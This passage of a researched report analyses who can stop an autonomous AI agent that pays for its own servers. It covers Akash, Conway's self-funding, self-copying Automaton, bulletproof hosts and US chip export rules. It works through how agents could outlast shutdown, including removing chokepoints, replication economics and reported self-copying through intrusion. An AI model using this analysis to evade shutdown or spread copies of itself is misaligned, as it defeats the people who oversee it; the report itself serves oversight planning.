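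Neither AEP-82 nor the marketplace rules give voters a way to close a particular lease. Voters could in principle do it through a software upgrade, since an upgrade can rewrite the ledger's stored data. The June 2026 upgrade erased the network's entire price history, and Akash Network's *Network Upgrades* lists a repair to escrow payments in the next upgrade, scheduled for 6 November 2026. Using an upgrade against a single tenant would need a proposal, new software and enough votes.

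It would also be slow. Seth's *Akash Network Upgrade Vote Hits 100% "Yes"* reports that voting on the October 2025 upgrade ran from the 21st to the 28th and needed a turnout of 33.4%. Turnout had reached 42.31% while voting was still open. That upgrade added a faster procedure for urgent proposals, but even a few days of voting is far longer than a host needs to switch off a machine. A tenant spending $16 an hour from a $2,500 balance would run out of money before an ordinary seven-day vote ended.

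Validators, the operators whose computers add blocks to the ledger, carry out the upgrades that voters approve. They could in principle agree to ignore transactions from a tenant's wallet, which would prevent the tenant from topping up its escrow or renting another machine with that wallet. The tenant's program would keep running on the balance already in escrow, and another wallet could still add to that balance.

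If validators stopped the whole blockchain, payments would stop but programs would probably keep running. Akash charges by the block, so no new charges would build up during the stoppage, and each host would have to decide whether to continue unpaid. A notice window would keep running because its deadline depends on clock time, but the host couldn't close the lease on the ledger until blocks resumed. In *Akash on Shared Security*, Akash Network asks other blockchains to offer to secure it in place of its own validators. If this goes ahead, much of the validators' power would pass to another network's operators.

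### Auditors

Auditors vouch only for hosts. Under Akash Network's *Trusted Providers* (2020), anyone with enough public trust can be an auditor without permission, and tenants choose which auditors to rely on by naming them in their orders. If an auditor withdraws an endorsement, the host may lose future customers, but the withdrawal doesn't end its existing leases.

AEP-86 would replace this with auditors approved by token holders, who would post bonds of 1,000 to 100,000 AKT. If two auditors' ratings of the same host differ by more than one level, the ledger would cancel both ratings and freeze both bonds until a vote resolves the dispute or 90 days pass.

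AEP-86's contact requirements are the part of the proposal that would help most in stopping a program. A host at any level above the lowest would need an identified operator and a working contact channel. It would have to answer critical incidents, such as security breaches, within 72 hours at the second-lowest level and within one hour at the highest. A victim of an attack could then reach someone able to switch off the machine, and finding that person is often the slowest part of the process. Unverified hosts could still bid on any order that doesn't require verification, so a tenant could avoid responsive hosts by choosing an unverified one.

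### The company behind the card payments

Customers who pay by card in Console may still depend on a company. Akash Network says that Console Air, which it also offers, preserves full "self-custody" for people who want to hold their own keys. That suggests that the ordinary Console holds the keys for at least some of its customers. Whoever holds a tenant's key can sign transactions as the tenant, including the one that closes a deployment. A company holding the keys could therefore stop a card customer's program as quickly as Vast.ai could, and the unspent ACT would return to a wallet that the company also controls. If a tenant held its own keys, the company could refuse further card payments but couldn't close the lease.

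Overclock Labs is probably the company that runs Console. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) for Homenode, another Akash-branded service, are a contract with Overclock Labs Inc. and require customers to settle disputes through individual arbitration. Homenode customers and the authorities therefore have a named company to complain to. A tenant who rents directly through the ledger can complain only to the host, which may be a registered business or an address with no name attached.

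## Conway Cloud: servers sold to software agents without an account

Akash lets anyone with a funded wallet rent a machine, but people still write most of the requests and choose most of the hosts. In February 2026 Sigil Wen, a software entrepreneur, launched Conway, a project whose intended customers are software agents. Its Conway Cloud service sells small servers and access to AI models for USDC, the dollar stablecoin, without asking for a name or password. Wen also published the Automaton, an open-source agent that buys these services for itself and stops when its money runs out.

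Wen said in an interview on 19 February that AI models are already intelligent enough for most work, according to TBPN Digest's summary, *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). He thinks they are held back because a person still has to sign in, hand over credentials or approve a payment whenever an agent needs a server or a domain name.

### The x402 payment exchange

Conway takes payment through x402, a protocol named after a web status code, 402 "Payment Required", that has existed for 28 years and that few sites used. The exchange has five steps, as described by Allen, Whiteside and colleagues, in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, a post by staff of the internet company Cloudflare:

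1. A program asks a server for something that costs money.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price and the address to pay.
3. The program repeats its request and attaches a signed authorisation to pay.
4. An intermediary, the "payment facilitator", checks the authorisation and settles the payment.
5. The server delivers what the program asked for and confirms the payment.

TBPN Digest credits x402 to both Anthropic and Coinbase. Allen and colleagues credit only Coinbase, which is probably right, since Cloudflare set up the protocol's foundation with Coinbase.

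The protocol doesn't require anonymity. Cloudflare has proposed a version in which the customer signs a promise to pay and the seller charges a card or bank account later. The seller would have to match the signature to a customer it knows. Cloudflare's software also lets developers decide whether a person must confirm each payment. Conway chose its policy of "no login, no KYC, no human approval" and could change it without changing the protocol.

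Conway uses x402 to sell prepaid credits, unlike a shop that charges for each request. According to Conway's guide to its Terminal, the program through which agents use the service, a tenant pays one of several set amounts from its wallet and spends the credits on servers and models. An Automaton gets an access key by signing a message with its wallet.

"Without an account" means that no account is in anybody's name. Conway still has a key, a credit balance and a payment history for each tenant, much as Vast.ai does, and it can disable the key or the balance. It also offers tenants an activity log and a history of the commands run on each server, so it can probably read both. Conway may be able to find out what a tenant did more easily than an Akash host could, but it may have more trouble than AWS in identifying the tenant.

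The Terminal has tools for checking and adding credit, but none for changing it back into USDC. Tenants can spend unused USDC elsewhere, but they should probably treat credit as money already spent.

### The Automaton

*Automaton*, Conway Research's documentation for its agent, describes a program that repeatedly reads its instructions, history and credit balance, asks a model what to do next, carries out the answer and records the result. The program can run commands, edit its own code, register domains and make payments. It creates its own wallet when it first starts.

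The agent also changes its behavior as its balance falls. With plenty of credit, it uses an advanced model. When credit is low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks. At the next level down, it thinks as little as possible and looks for any source of income, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

An agent runs for longer than B / p, because the price p falls as the balance B does. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has 100 dollars and spends 10 dollars a day until 20 dollars remain, then 2 dollars a day until 5 dollars remain, and then 50 cents a day. It runs for 8 days, then 7.5, then 10, or 25.5 days in total. At a constant 10 dollars a day, it would have stopped after 10 days. An operator waiting for an abandoned agent to run out of money could therefore wait more than twice as long as expected, although the agent can do little in the last weeks.

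An Automaton can also copy itself by renting another server, putting some of its money in a new wallet for the copy and writing the copy's instructions. Copying only keeps the agents running longer if the copy earns money. If an agent with 100 dollars gives half to a copy and each spends 10 dollars a day, both stop after five days, whereas the original alone would have lasted ten. Copying does make the agent harder to stop, because anyone who closes the first wallet or server also has to find the second.

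The Automaton gives each copy of itself a program, a set of instructions and some money. The model that makes the copy's decisions stays on the supplier's computers, and the copy has to pay for it as the original does.

Conway Research gives the agent three written laws, which tell it never to harm people, to earn money only through honest work and never to deceive. The first law takes priority over the agent's own survival. The program prevents the agent from editing these laws, and the agent's creator may inspect every change it makes to itself. But the licence lets anyone modify the code, so the laws apply only to copies whose owners have left them in, and only as far as the model obeys them.

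Each Automaton also registers its identity on Base, the blockchain it uses for payments. This gives investigators a public list of agents and wallets to start from, but a modified copy could skip the registration.

A creator who runs an agent on their own computer can stop it by closing the program. For an agent running elsewhere, the documentation shows commands for checking its status, reading its logs and sending it money, but none for stopping the agent or taking the money back.

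### Who supplies the machines

Wen hasn't named his supplier. In the interview he said he bought server credits 1,000 dollars at a time on personal credit cards, so at least at the beginning another company owned the computers. He said that demand from agents used up the credits within minutes and that he had reached his cards' limits. According to a later note in the Automaton's documentation, he had bought more "baremetal" servers, meaning whole physical machines.

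The technical details don't identify that company. Conway's two regions are called "eu-north" and "us-east", which resemble AWS's names, but many hosting companies use similar ones. Conway divides its machines with Firecracker, which AWS wrote but released for anyone to use.

Conway's tenants are anonymous, but its supplier may still check the identity of Wen, who is a customer with a name and a credit card. If the supplier's terms are like AWS's, it could suspend his account because one agent attacked another computer, which would stop every agent on those machines. Wen's card issuers could also limit the service without knowing it existed. Once his cards reached their limits, Conway could have no server to sell, even to an agent with the money to pay.

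Conway's guide names no company as the other party to the contract and gives no refund rule, grounds for suspension or notice period. As of February, Wen had not announced a company or any outside funding. If Conway deletes a server, the tenant therefore has no published promise to rely on and would have difficulty knowing whom to sue.

It isn't clear whether the service still operates. In June 2026, version 2.0.9 of the Terminal was still available for download and its guide still explained how to buy credit, but both could have stayed online after the servers shut down. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, published the week Conway attracted attention, called Conway's ability to deliver at any meaningful scale unverified.

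### What could be cut, and by whom

| Party | What it supplies | What it can cut off | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, which issues USDC | The money | The tokens at one address | Credit already bought, and money in other wallets |
| Conway | Servers, credit and access to models | One tenant, or all of them | USDC in the wallet, and any copy elsewhere |
| Owner of Conway's servers | Physical machines | Every tenant on those machines | USDC in the wallet, and any copy elsewhere |
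| Model suppliers, such as OpenAI | The answers that direct the agent | Conway's access, and so that of all its tenants | The server and its files |
| Domain registrars | Web addresses | One address, or all of Conway's | A running program that customers can't easily reach |

Conway can act most precisely, because it can delete one tenant's server and leave the others running. Since the tenant has no contract to invoke, the time a cancellation takes (A) is close to zero. The owner of the servers could act as quickly, but might have to stop many tenants to stop one.

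Action against the money is slower. Marino and Juels (2026) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* that nobody can freeze a cryptocurrency account. Circle, however, can freeze USDC at a chosen address. Like blocking a card, this doesn't affect credit the agent has already bought. Marino and Juels also point out that even when nobody can freeze the coins, control is still possible where people exchange them for ordinary money, goods or services. Conway is one of these places because it sells servers for cryptocurrency.

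The model may be the hardest dependency to replace. Conway's largest server has four virtual processors, 8 gigabytes of memory and no GPU, which isn't enough to run an advanced model. If a model supplier refuses to serve an agent, the agent's server keeps running, but the agent has no model to decide its next step. In February, the Automaton's documentation listed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot. The Terminal's guide from June mentions only OpenAI's, and its examples, such as GPT-4o, are old. If that is the full range, OpenAI could disable every agent that relies on Conway for its model by closing one customer's access.

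When a tenant opens a server to the internet, Conway gives it an address ending in life.conway.tech. The registrar for conway.tech could disable all these addresses at once, and probably also the address through which agents buy credit. This wouldn't stop the programs themselves, but it could cut off their income. Agents with their own domains would lose only the address for buying credit.

### Agents that pay for themselves outside tests

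Wen says that thousands of Automatons check for new versions of their software and decide by themselves whether to upgrade. Those checks show that people have started many copies, but not that any copy earns enough to cover its costs. Wen wouldn't say which ways of making money were working, since agents with a profitable strategy would lose it by revealing it. He expects most Automatons to fail and a few to do very well. No one has independently checked his claims, and the servers were charged to his credit cards.

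Marino and Juels describe Terminal of Truths, an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet that promoted a token called GOAT until its holding was worth more than 1 million dollars. They don't report that the agent bought any computing. The agent on the DN42 network started its own machines using its operator's AWS key and credit card. None of these cases is a confirmed example of an agent that earned money, rented its own machine and kept running after people stopped paying.

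Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to Conway for a different reason. According to Bankless, he said that such agents "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI", meaning that people take longer to notice and correct what the software does. In the formula for running time, this increases D. The developer Nader Dabit replied that progress in cryptocurrency has usually come from people who released strange things before anyone understood them. Wen's defence is that an open project lets the public watch how such agents develop. Open code helps people predict what an agent might do, but somebody has to look at a particular agent's server to notice it doing harm.

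### Qureshi's claim

Haseeb Qureshi, a cryptocurrency investor, thinks agents need much less than Conway offers. In Bankless' *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026), a March podcast, he argued that nobody can enforce the law against an agent that controls its own resources. "You can't throw an AI agent in jail," he said, concluding that agents' advantage over people is in crime. Around September he went further, claiming that self-held cryptocurrency and open GPU networks are already enough for AI systems to copy themselves.

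The argument works by removing the parties in the table one at a time. An agent that holds a coin without an issuer doesn't depend on Circle. On an open network such as Akash, it can rent from many hosts instead of relying on Conway, and if a host ends its lease, it can use the same wallet to look for another. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can't take them back. An agent that runs such a model on rented GPUs doesn't depend on OpenAI. If it runs copies on several hosts' machines, no single host can end them all. The agent then needs only enough money, which it can earn online.

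It is hard for a model to earn enough money to pay for its own compute. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 H100s, and in practice probably 16. At the illustrative price of 2 dollars per GPU-hour, running one copy costs 768 dollars a day, or about 23,000 dollars a month. A smaller model that fits on a single GPU costs 48 dollars a day, but is less likely to earn that much.

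Machines may also be scarce. SemiAnalysis' reviewers waited hours on Akash without getting a GPU, and a copy has to compete with other customers for whatever is available. Large providers with plenty of GPUs generally require a payment card or a contract.

An agent's immunity from prison doesn't protect its machines, because every copy runs on hardware owned by someone who can go to prison. On Akash, anyone who identifies the agent's wallet can look up all the hosts that rent to it. Qureshi is right that there may be nobody to punish, but stopping the agent doesn't require punishment.

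The disagreement is really about whether copies appear faster than people remove them. Let e be what a copy earns each day, c its daily cost, s the money it takes to start another copy, and L the average time a copy runs before somebody stops it. A copy can afford a new one every s / (e − c) days, so the number of copies grows only if

s / (e − c) < L

Suppose a copy uses one GPU at 48 dollars a day and gives each new copy 480 dollars, enough to run for ten days. A copy that earns 60 dollars a day can afford a new one every 40 days, while one that earns 96 can afford a new one every 10 days. If hosts remove copies after two weeks on average, the copies earning 60 dollars die out and those earning 96 grow in number. An agent that earns less than it costs to run can't keep copying itself for long, however open the network is.

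This simple model ignores the chance that the agent can't find a machine, which would favour the people trying to stop it, and the chance that copies share savings, which would favour the agent. But it shows why Qureshi's claim isn't true or false in general. Open networks and self-held money make L longer because they remove the parties that can stop every copy at once, but they don't raise e.

### What tests show about the skills involved

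An agent with the necessary resources must also be able to use them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability with a set of tasks called RepliBench. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that success on some of the skills needed for self-replication had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Obtaining computing power without help is one of the skills AISI tracks.

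AISI cautions that the improvement appears only in controlled, simplified environments. Its tests use simulated payment processors and cloud companies where possible. Unlike a real seller, a simulated one may not block a suspicious card, run out of GPUs or respond to a victim's complaint.

The tests also examine the skills separately. According to AISI, a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but a model that can do them all might still fail to combine them. If replication took five steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed about 8% of the time. An agent that can retry would do better, and real steps aren't independent, so this calculation only illustrates how much scores on separate skills can differ from the success rate for the whole sequence.

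Later experiments tested complete self-copying, but through theft instead of purchase. The website Live in the Future reports that Palisade Research had AI agents break into other computers and copy themselves there. The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. These results can't be added to AISI's series because the tasks are different, and they don't measure how well an agent can earn money or rent a machine. They do suggest that the technical part of copying is no longer the main obstacle.

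Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype computer virus from researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions. The virus breaks into computers, runs an AI model with published weights on their GPUs, and uses the model to find ways to infect more machines. Because it needs no wallet, none of the payment controls in the table work against it. In the inequality above, both c and s fall close to zero, and the number of copies depends on how fast the virus spreads and how fast owners clean their machines.

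According to MindStudio, a software company, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever also warned around the time of Qureshi's claim that smaller GPU rental companies have weak security and could be the next target for agents trying to copy themselves. He urged them to strengthen their security and asked companies with strong security models to help. An agent that broke into such a company would not lose access when a prepaid balance ran out or a lease expired. The company could still switch the machine off, but it would first have to notice the intrusion.

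## Zservers: police seizure of a host that ignored complaints

The small GPU companies in Sutskever's warning would presumably shut down a rogue agent once they noticed it. A bulletproof host rents out servers and promises its customers not to shut them down. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *"Bulletproof" hosting providers* (2025) notes that criminals also rent from ordinary hosts or break into them, but an ordinary host will probably cooperate with police and act on victims' complaints. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026), a letter to parliament, describes bulletproof hosts as barely supervising their customers, and some of them advertise that they ignore police requests and orders.

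In the formula for running time, a host's promise to ignore complaints mainly affects A, the time a cancellation takes. A has no upper limit if the company that could stop the program refuses to. The promise does little to lengthen D, because a victim can often trace an attack to a server and complain the same day.

### Fourteen years of selling openly

Zservers was based in Barnaul, Siberia. *Zservers* (2025), by Intel 471, a security company that monitors crime forums, traces it to an August 2010 advertisement for hosting "loyal to abuse". The seller allowed botnets and phishing but banned spam and fraud. The American sanctions listing, reproduced in *US Treasury Report*, gives the founding date as 25 February 2011. The company therefore sold its service for about 14 years before governments acted against it.

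American officials allege that in 2023 a Lebanese company complained to Zservers about a server involved in an attack by LockBit, a group that uses ransomware to lock victims' files until they pay. According to Intel 471, the officials say that an administrator, Aleksandr Mishin, had a colleague move the attacker to a new internet address, then told the company that the old address was cut off. The company could not easily tell this from a real cancellation.

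Zservers was probably a tenant as well. Its internal records, leaked around September 2024, included screenshots that seemed to show Mishin's accounts at several legitimate hosting companies, one of them Dutch. He allegedly resold servers he ordered there. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), a joint guide for internet providers from New Zealand's NCSC, warns that bulletproof hosts increasingly resell capacity from legitimate companies that may not know it. Those companies can cancel the bulletproof host's contract, which stops everything its customers run on the rented machines. After the sanctions, one forum user dismissed Zservers as a "typical resource seller" that a data centre could take down whenever police asked.

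Dutch police use this weakness by sending hosting companies in the Netherlands a letter listing businesses that present themselves as bulletproof, as they did in March 2026 and in earlier years. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security calls the letter effective because companies that were unaware of such customers can end their contracts immediately, but it gives no figures. A supplier willing to use its termination clause doesn't need a court order.

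### What the sanctions cut off

On 11 February 2025 the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia jointly sanctioned Zservers. (Australia dates its decision 12 February, local time.) The United States also sanctioned two administrators, Australia sanctioned five people, and the United Kingdom sanctioned six people and a British front company, XHOST.

Each country imposed sanctions under its own law. The U.S. State Department's *Sanctioning Key Infrastructure Enabling Russia-Based Ransomware Attacks* (2025) cites Executive Order 13694, a presidential order on malicious cyber activity, as amended by Order 14144. Britain used its cyber sanctions regime, according to the law firm Willkie's *United States, United Kingdom and Australia impose joint sanctions* (2025). Anyone in Australia who supplies Zservers or deals with its assets, including its cryptocurrency wallets, risks up to ten years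 in prison, according to the Australian Federal Police's *AFP joins global crackdown on cybercriminal infrastructure provider* (2025). None of the three governments announced criminal charges, and sanctions don't require a conviction.

Sanctions require banks in the sanctioning countries to freeze the host's money, and data centres, network operators and software sellers there to stop serving it. Suppliers must stop even if the host has prepaid, because the law forbids the service itself. They don't need to find evidence of abuse if the host is on the sanctions list.

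Sanctions have less effect on money that never passes through those companies. The American listing includes three bitcoin addresses, so exchanges that comply with the sanctions can refuse coins from them. But Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that Zservers had sold its coins through exchanges that don't check identities and through Garantex, a Russian exchange that the United States sanctioned in 2022.

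The European Union wasn't among the three, so a Dutch data centre had no EU ban on Zservers to obey. Zservers' customers could keep using credit they had already bought while the company kept its machines online, much as an agent with credit at a GPU seller could have kept using it during the British freeze on Wirecard's cards. Authorities needed a different legal power to stop the machines in Amsterdam.

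### The raid in Amsterdam

Dutch police seized 127 servers from a data centre in Amsterdam. CyberInsider's *Police Dismantle Bulletproof Hosting Provider ZServers/XHost* dates the raid to 12 February, and Kovacs's *127 Servers of Bulletproof Hosting Service Zservers Seized by Dutch Police* reports that police announced it on the 13th. They had been investigating for more than a year, since well before the sanctions, and made no arrests.

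Kovacs doesn't report which legal provision the police used. According to the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, prosecutors prefer to start by asking the host to remove illegal material. If that fails, they can in some cases order removal under Article 125p of the Code of Criminal Procedure, with an investigating judge's permission. The minister writes that these steps will often be insufficient against hosts that knowingly help criminals, and that criminal law offers other means, for instance during an investigation. The Amsterdam seizure followed a long investigation, so police most likely used their ordinary powers to seize evidence.

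CyberInsider reports that the raid was the first time Dutch authorities had physically shut down a bulletproof host. This is probably wrong, because The Register's *Huygens if true* (2019) describes an earlier police operation against such a host, also in Amsterdam, that involved five servers.

When police unplug a server, it stops no matter how much the tenant has paid, and police don't need to know the tenant's name. Suppose two tenants rent identical servers from the host for 50 dollars a month, one paying monthly and the other a year in advance. If police unplug both servers after two months, the tenant who paid for the year loses 500 dollars of unused service.

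The delay comes before the seizure, during the investigation. A tenant renting one GPU with 5,000 dollars would run out of money months before an investigation of more than a year reached the data centre, so only tenants who kept paying would still be there. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security admits that such investigations take months or years, while most cases need immediate action.

### What customers lost

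Investigators began analysing the servers, which held websites, hacking tools and data stolen from victims. Customers without backups lost their files, which the police now had. AWS, by contrast, normally gives departing customers 30 days to retrieve their data.

Neither Kovacs nor Intel 471 mentions refunds. Most customers probably lost whatever they had prepaid for the seized machines, because they could pay anonymously in cryptocurrency and would have to ask a sanctioned Russian company for their money back. Some may have received replacements, because a Zservers account on a crime forum announced after the sanctions that existing customers could still request service.

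Zservers had already failed to keep its promise of anonymity. The records leaked in 2024 included customers' email and internet addresses, and a seller offered more than 9,500 client records with passwords and card details.

### Whether the hosts came back

A month after the raid, Zservers' website was still online, but the company wasn't accepting new customers. Its accounts had gone quiet on the crime forums, where one user predicted that it would return under another name. Intel 471 thought this plausible but hadn't seen it happen by 11 March 2025.

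Stark Industries, a British-registered host, was sanctioned but not raided. It appeared two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and became a frequent source of attacks linked to Russia. The EU sanctioned it on 20 May 2025, but news of the plan had leaked 12 days earlier. *One Step Ahead*, by the security company Recorded Future, dates the first transfers of Stark's infrastructure to 10 April. Nine days after the sanctions, the business took the name THE.Hosting and transferred its assets to a Dutch company, WorkTitans, according to Recorded Future (2025). KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) concluded that the sanctions had done little to stop the rebranding and transfer.

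The servers kept running until 18 May 2026, almost a year after the listing, when Dutch financial investigators seized more than 800 of them and arrested two men. The investigators suspect the men of making economic resources available to sanctioned parties, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The sanctions gave them grounds for the seizure because supplying a listed company is a crime in the Netherlands. A message to customers said that their data was lost and couldn't be recovered.

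Andrey Nesterenko, one of the arrested men, runs the company that connected the servers to the internet. He denies evading sanctions and says the hardware and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the listing. He also says closing a legitimate Dutch company harms many people who have done nothing wrong. Whatever the court decides, a seizure stops every tenant on the machines, including any innocent ones.

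Other cases since Zservers follow a similar pattern:

| Host | What authorities did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Zservers | Sanctions on 11 February 2025; police seized 127 servers | Website stayed online and the company took no new customers, as of March 2025 |
| Stark Industries | EU sanctions on 20 May 2025; investigators seized more than 800 servers a year later | New name and new owner after the sanctions; customers lost their data after the seizure |
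| Aeza Group | American sanctions on 1 July 2025, with no seizure | Its internet addresses began moving to another company's network 19 days later |
| CrazyRDP | Dutch police seized about 250 physical servers on 12 November 2025 | Thousands of virtual servers went offline |
| Media Land | American, British and Australian sanctions on 19 November 2025; a Russian court put its operator under house arrest by April 2026 | Many customers' sites were still running in June 2026 |

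Silent Push, another security company, detected Aeza's move. TechRadar's *Bulletproof hosting service shut down in massive police sting* identifies CrazyRDP. Each seizure took machines out of service but didn't necessarily end the business. Hosts that faced only sanctions had time to move.

Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerges* (2026) measured what was left of the service run by Media Land's operator, Alexander Volosovik. Before he disappeared from the forums in April 2026, Intel 471 was tracking 2,240 of his customers' web domains. In June, 1,439 were still active, and 1,156 of those still used infrastructure known to be his. That is about 80% of the surviving domains, the figure Intel 471 gives, and about 52% of the original 2,240. Another 13% of the original domains had moved elsewhere, some to large companies such as Cloudflare. The other 36% were no longer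 active, but criminals often abandon domains quickly anyway, so the disruption may explain only part of that loss.

### Machines outside the reach of police

Dutch police could seize servers in an Amsterdam data centre, but Zservers also had servers in the United States, Russia, Bulgaria and Finland, according to American officials cited by ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. Police can seize a machine only if they know where it is and the country it is in is willing to act. Russia generally isn't, and the State Department accuses it of offering cybercriminals a safe harbour. Sanctions are also limited, because a Russian data centre that does no business in the sanctioning countries risks little by serving a sanctioned company.

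Criminals also spread their work over servers in several countries, which slows investigators who must deal with different laws and procedures. An agent that rented from many small hosts through a market such as Akash would cause the same difficulty even if every host were honest. The Dutch government would like hosts to verify their customers' identities, but it is seeking a European requirement because it fears a national rule would drive the worst hosts to other EU countries.

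Australia's signals intelligence agency reportedly reached data on Zservers' machines without seizing them. According to a report cited by Intel 471, its analysts studied the administrators' routines and, when a group of the administrators went out one evening, deleted 520 gigabytes of medical data stolen from an Australian health insurer. Few victims could expect that kind of help, and deleting files doesn't stop a host from renting out the machine again.

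Russia sometimes acts against its own hosts, as it did against Volosovik, but that was a payment fraud case. Amsterdam police seized the machines and arrested nobody, whereas the Russian case put Volosovik under house arrest and left most of his known infrastructure running. Intel 471 suggests that somebody else may be maintaining the service, or that customers' existing setups continue to work without him.

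## The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

Dutch police could unplug Zservers' machines because the machines were in Amsterdam. American export controls can affect machines in other countries because they apply to certain chips wherever the chips are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, decides which foreign buyers may have advanced American chips and what they may use them for. But until November 2026, BIS had no rule written for customers who only rent time on a chip.

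### Why rented computing was outside the rules

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology. A company exports one of these when it ships or transmits it to another country. In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that a company renting out computing power is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The user sends a program to the machine and gets results back, and the chip stays where it is.

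Remote access became important after October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company couldn't buy an Nvidia H100 but could rent one in Malaysia. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, but Chinese customers had little reason to smuggle chips they could legally rent.

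In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but didn't say whether this covered a tenant renting the chips. BIS addressed one narrow case of remote use in a rule published on 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). A buyer in China who receives chips under licence must check its own customers so that prohibited parties can't use the chips remotely.

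### Two earlier attempts

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out servers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have had to record each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, IP addresses, and means and source of payment, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

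The proposal would also have let the Secretary of Commerce impose "special measures" if foreign customers were using American servers for attacks. The Secretary could have prohibited or restricted accounts for a particular customer or for customers in a whole country. A prepaid balance would not have protected a customer, because the order would have applied to the account.

No final rule appears to have followed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reports on model training. The identity checks rest on a separate order, which he signed in January 2021, so the department could probably return to them without new legislation.

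The other attempt was a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of a chip as it controls shipment. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate hasn't, and WilmerHale confirmed in mid-November that it was not law. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Congress has since concentrated on the chips themselves. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes bipartisan pressure for stricter controls after new allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping provide restricted chips to China. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.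 The Remote Access Security Act isn't among the three that Eastland names.

### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule in mid-November 2026 without waiting for the bill. An interim final rule takes effect before the public has commented on it. This one took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the government was divided over issuing the rule.

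The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers that contain them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides a large volume of computing to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or one of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations), which include China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

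The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "transfer" in an unusually broad sense. It also covers a data centre that imported its chips lawfully and later begins to provide significant computing to a restricted company. Although the chips haven't moved, their use has changed, and the owner or operator needs a licence for that change, even if the operator had no part in importing them.

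A seller can't avoid the rule by asking no questions, because "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability of a prohibited use, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. A chip seller is expected to obtain the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't supply them, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use until it resolves the doubt. Sellers must also keep records of the checks and warn buyers that a later change of use may need a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

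The licence requirement also depends on who the customer's own clients are. If a data centre in Japan rents chips to a Japanese company that trains a model for a Chinese one, the computing counts as provided for the Chinese company. The only exception is for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

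Exporters now also need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. The requirement affects how many machines hosts in those countries can buy, so it matters less to a tenant already using one.

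### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

The licence requirement in § 744.24 begins when restricted companies have access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast a chip can calculate. It is

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bits per number)

A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations because it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Multiplying a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits gives it credit for more precise calculations. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824. National Law Review uses 15,832, a difference due to rounding. The threshold applies to the total for all the chips, so it comes to 758 or 759 H100s, depending on the figure used.

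| Hardware | TPP each | Number needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips, or 95 servers of eight |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
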